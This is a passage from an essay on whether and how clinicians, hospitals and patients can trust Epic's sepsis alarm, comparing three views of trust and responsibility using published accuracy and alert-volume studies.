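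On this view, the alarm did not fail the man, because it did its job of giving the doctor a reason to look at him. If it had stayed silent, that would have been an equipment failure, like a rope breaking under a climber. The alarm was known to miss 18% of cases, so one miss would not show that the hospital had been wrong to use it. This view helps explain whether relying on the alarm was reasonable, but it gives no way to identify anyone who owes the man's family an explanation.

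### Trusting Epic and the hospital

Someone who trusts the people behind the alarm would have asked Epic how it decided which patients had sepsis, who had checked its figures, and what it would do about faults. Epic's claimed AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 was precise enough for outsiders to test. Epic says its customers could see the formula and information about how it trained the model, but the Michigan researchers complained that vendors' performance documents were confidential and not peer-reviewed. Hospitals, unlike patients, could have discovered the problem with billing codes before buying the model.

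On this view, trust also depends on the hospital, including who chose the threshold and whether that person can change it. The view helps the doctor less at the bedside, because a company's honesty doesn't show whether this man has sepsis. She should follow the hospital's procedure, record why she disagreed with the alarm, and report any pattern of false alarms to someone who can act on it.

If she examined him carefully, she may not be to blame for what happened to him. The hospital failed him if it never tested the alarm on its own patients, or if it kept the old version after learning that early alarms at Michigan were worthless. Epic failed him if it knew of a relevant fault and did not disclose it. The responsibility gap, the worry that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does, hardly arises with the old version, because customers could read its formula.

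The new version is harder to follow, but training it locally makes the hospital one of its makers. At Mass General Brigham, Epic specified the design, while local staff matched the inputs to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 visits. A faulty alarm at a hospital that has done this is not simply the vendor's product.

### Trusting the doctor and the alarm together

On the hybrid view, the right evidence would show whether doctors and nurses treat sepsis better with the alarm than without it, and whether their judgments are better than the score alone. None of the accuracy figures quite shows this, and a trial that hides the scores from staff can't test either comparison.

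There is little evidence on whether the alarm helps patients. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when a hospital used the old version of Epic's model. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that the model improved outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the alert was introduced, but the study identified sepsis from billing codes. Staff watching more closely for sepsis may also have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived.

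A doctor who has appropriated the alarm, meaning that she has learned to use it competently and critically, would know when to give it more weight. At Mass General Brigham, it separated patients with and without sepsis better in the emergency department (AUC 0.90) than in intensive care (0.76). She would check whether the man's score had risen because of something she had ordered herself. She would also consider what his record leaves out, such as how much his hip hurts when he moves. Then she would make up her own mind. The hospital would have to let her, because if every alarm led automatically to treatment, there would be no joint judgement to trust.

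The human part of this hybrid is usually more than one person. Where a nurse sees the alert first, she decides whether to close it or call a huddle, and so whether the doctor ever considers it. Training only doctors would leave out the person who most often has to judge the alarm.

If the man is harmed, the joint judgement has failed, and only the people involved can answer for it. Holding the doctor responsible is fair if she had been trained, had time to examine him, and dismissed the alarm. It is much less fair if she had been getting 24 false alerts for every true one and had never learned how her earlier cases turned out. She would then be working next to the alarm without having appropriated it, and blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone.

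### Shared advice and real disagreements

All three views give reasons to test the alarm locally. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so a threshold copied from elsewhere could be badly wrong. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the older model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A defender of the first view would test locally to learn whether the alarm is reliable. A defender of the second would do so because a responsible hospital owes it to patients, and a defender of the third because staff cannot learn when to doubt an alarm if nobody has measured its mistakes.

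The three views also agree that the alarm should be monitored and that a named person should have the power to switch it off. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients triggering an alarm each day rose from 9% to 21% around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The total number of alarms rose by 43%, although the hospitals had a third fewer patients. The study did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker, so many of the extra alarms may have been justified. But nurses at Michigan reported that there were too many, and because their complaints reached people with the authority to act, the hospital was able to pause the alarm in April 2020.

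The views give different advice on three practical decisions.

| | The alarm | Epic and the hospital | Staff and alarm together |
|---|---|---|---|
| May staff override it? | Only where their overrides improve on its record | Yes, under rules the hospital will answer for | Yes, always, with feedback on how each case turned out |
| Whom should the hospital train first? | The analysts who test and adjust it | The managers who buy it, oversee it and handle complaints | The nurses and doctors who receive it |
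| Whom should the patient trust? | The alarm, as a reason for someone to examine him | The hospital | The doctor who examined him with the alarm in mind |

The three views differ only mildly on overriding the alarms at present, because the alarms are wrong too often for anyone to sensibly make them binding. The disagreement would become serious if a later version were right nine times out of ten. A defender of the first view might then require a second doctor's agreement before anyone could withhold antibiotics, while a defender of the third would worry that staff were losing the judgement they needed to recognise the one alarm in ten that was wrong.

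Hospitals face a more immediate choice about training, since few can afford to do all of it well. A hospital still using the old version would do better to spend the money on analysts who can test a replacement than on teaching nurses to interpret the alarm, because even a skilled user can learn nothing from early alarms that carry no information. Once a hospital has a version that works, its staff's ability to pick out the one or two true cases in every ten flagged patients probably matters more.

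The man with the bad hip cannot check any of this from his bed. Telling him to trust the alarm would be misleading, because most people it flags do not have sepsis. The doctor could honestly tell him that a program flagged him, that its alarms are usually false, and that she has examined him and will come back in an hour. He would then be trusting her to come back, and trusting the hospital to limit false alarms enough that she has time to.
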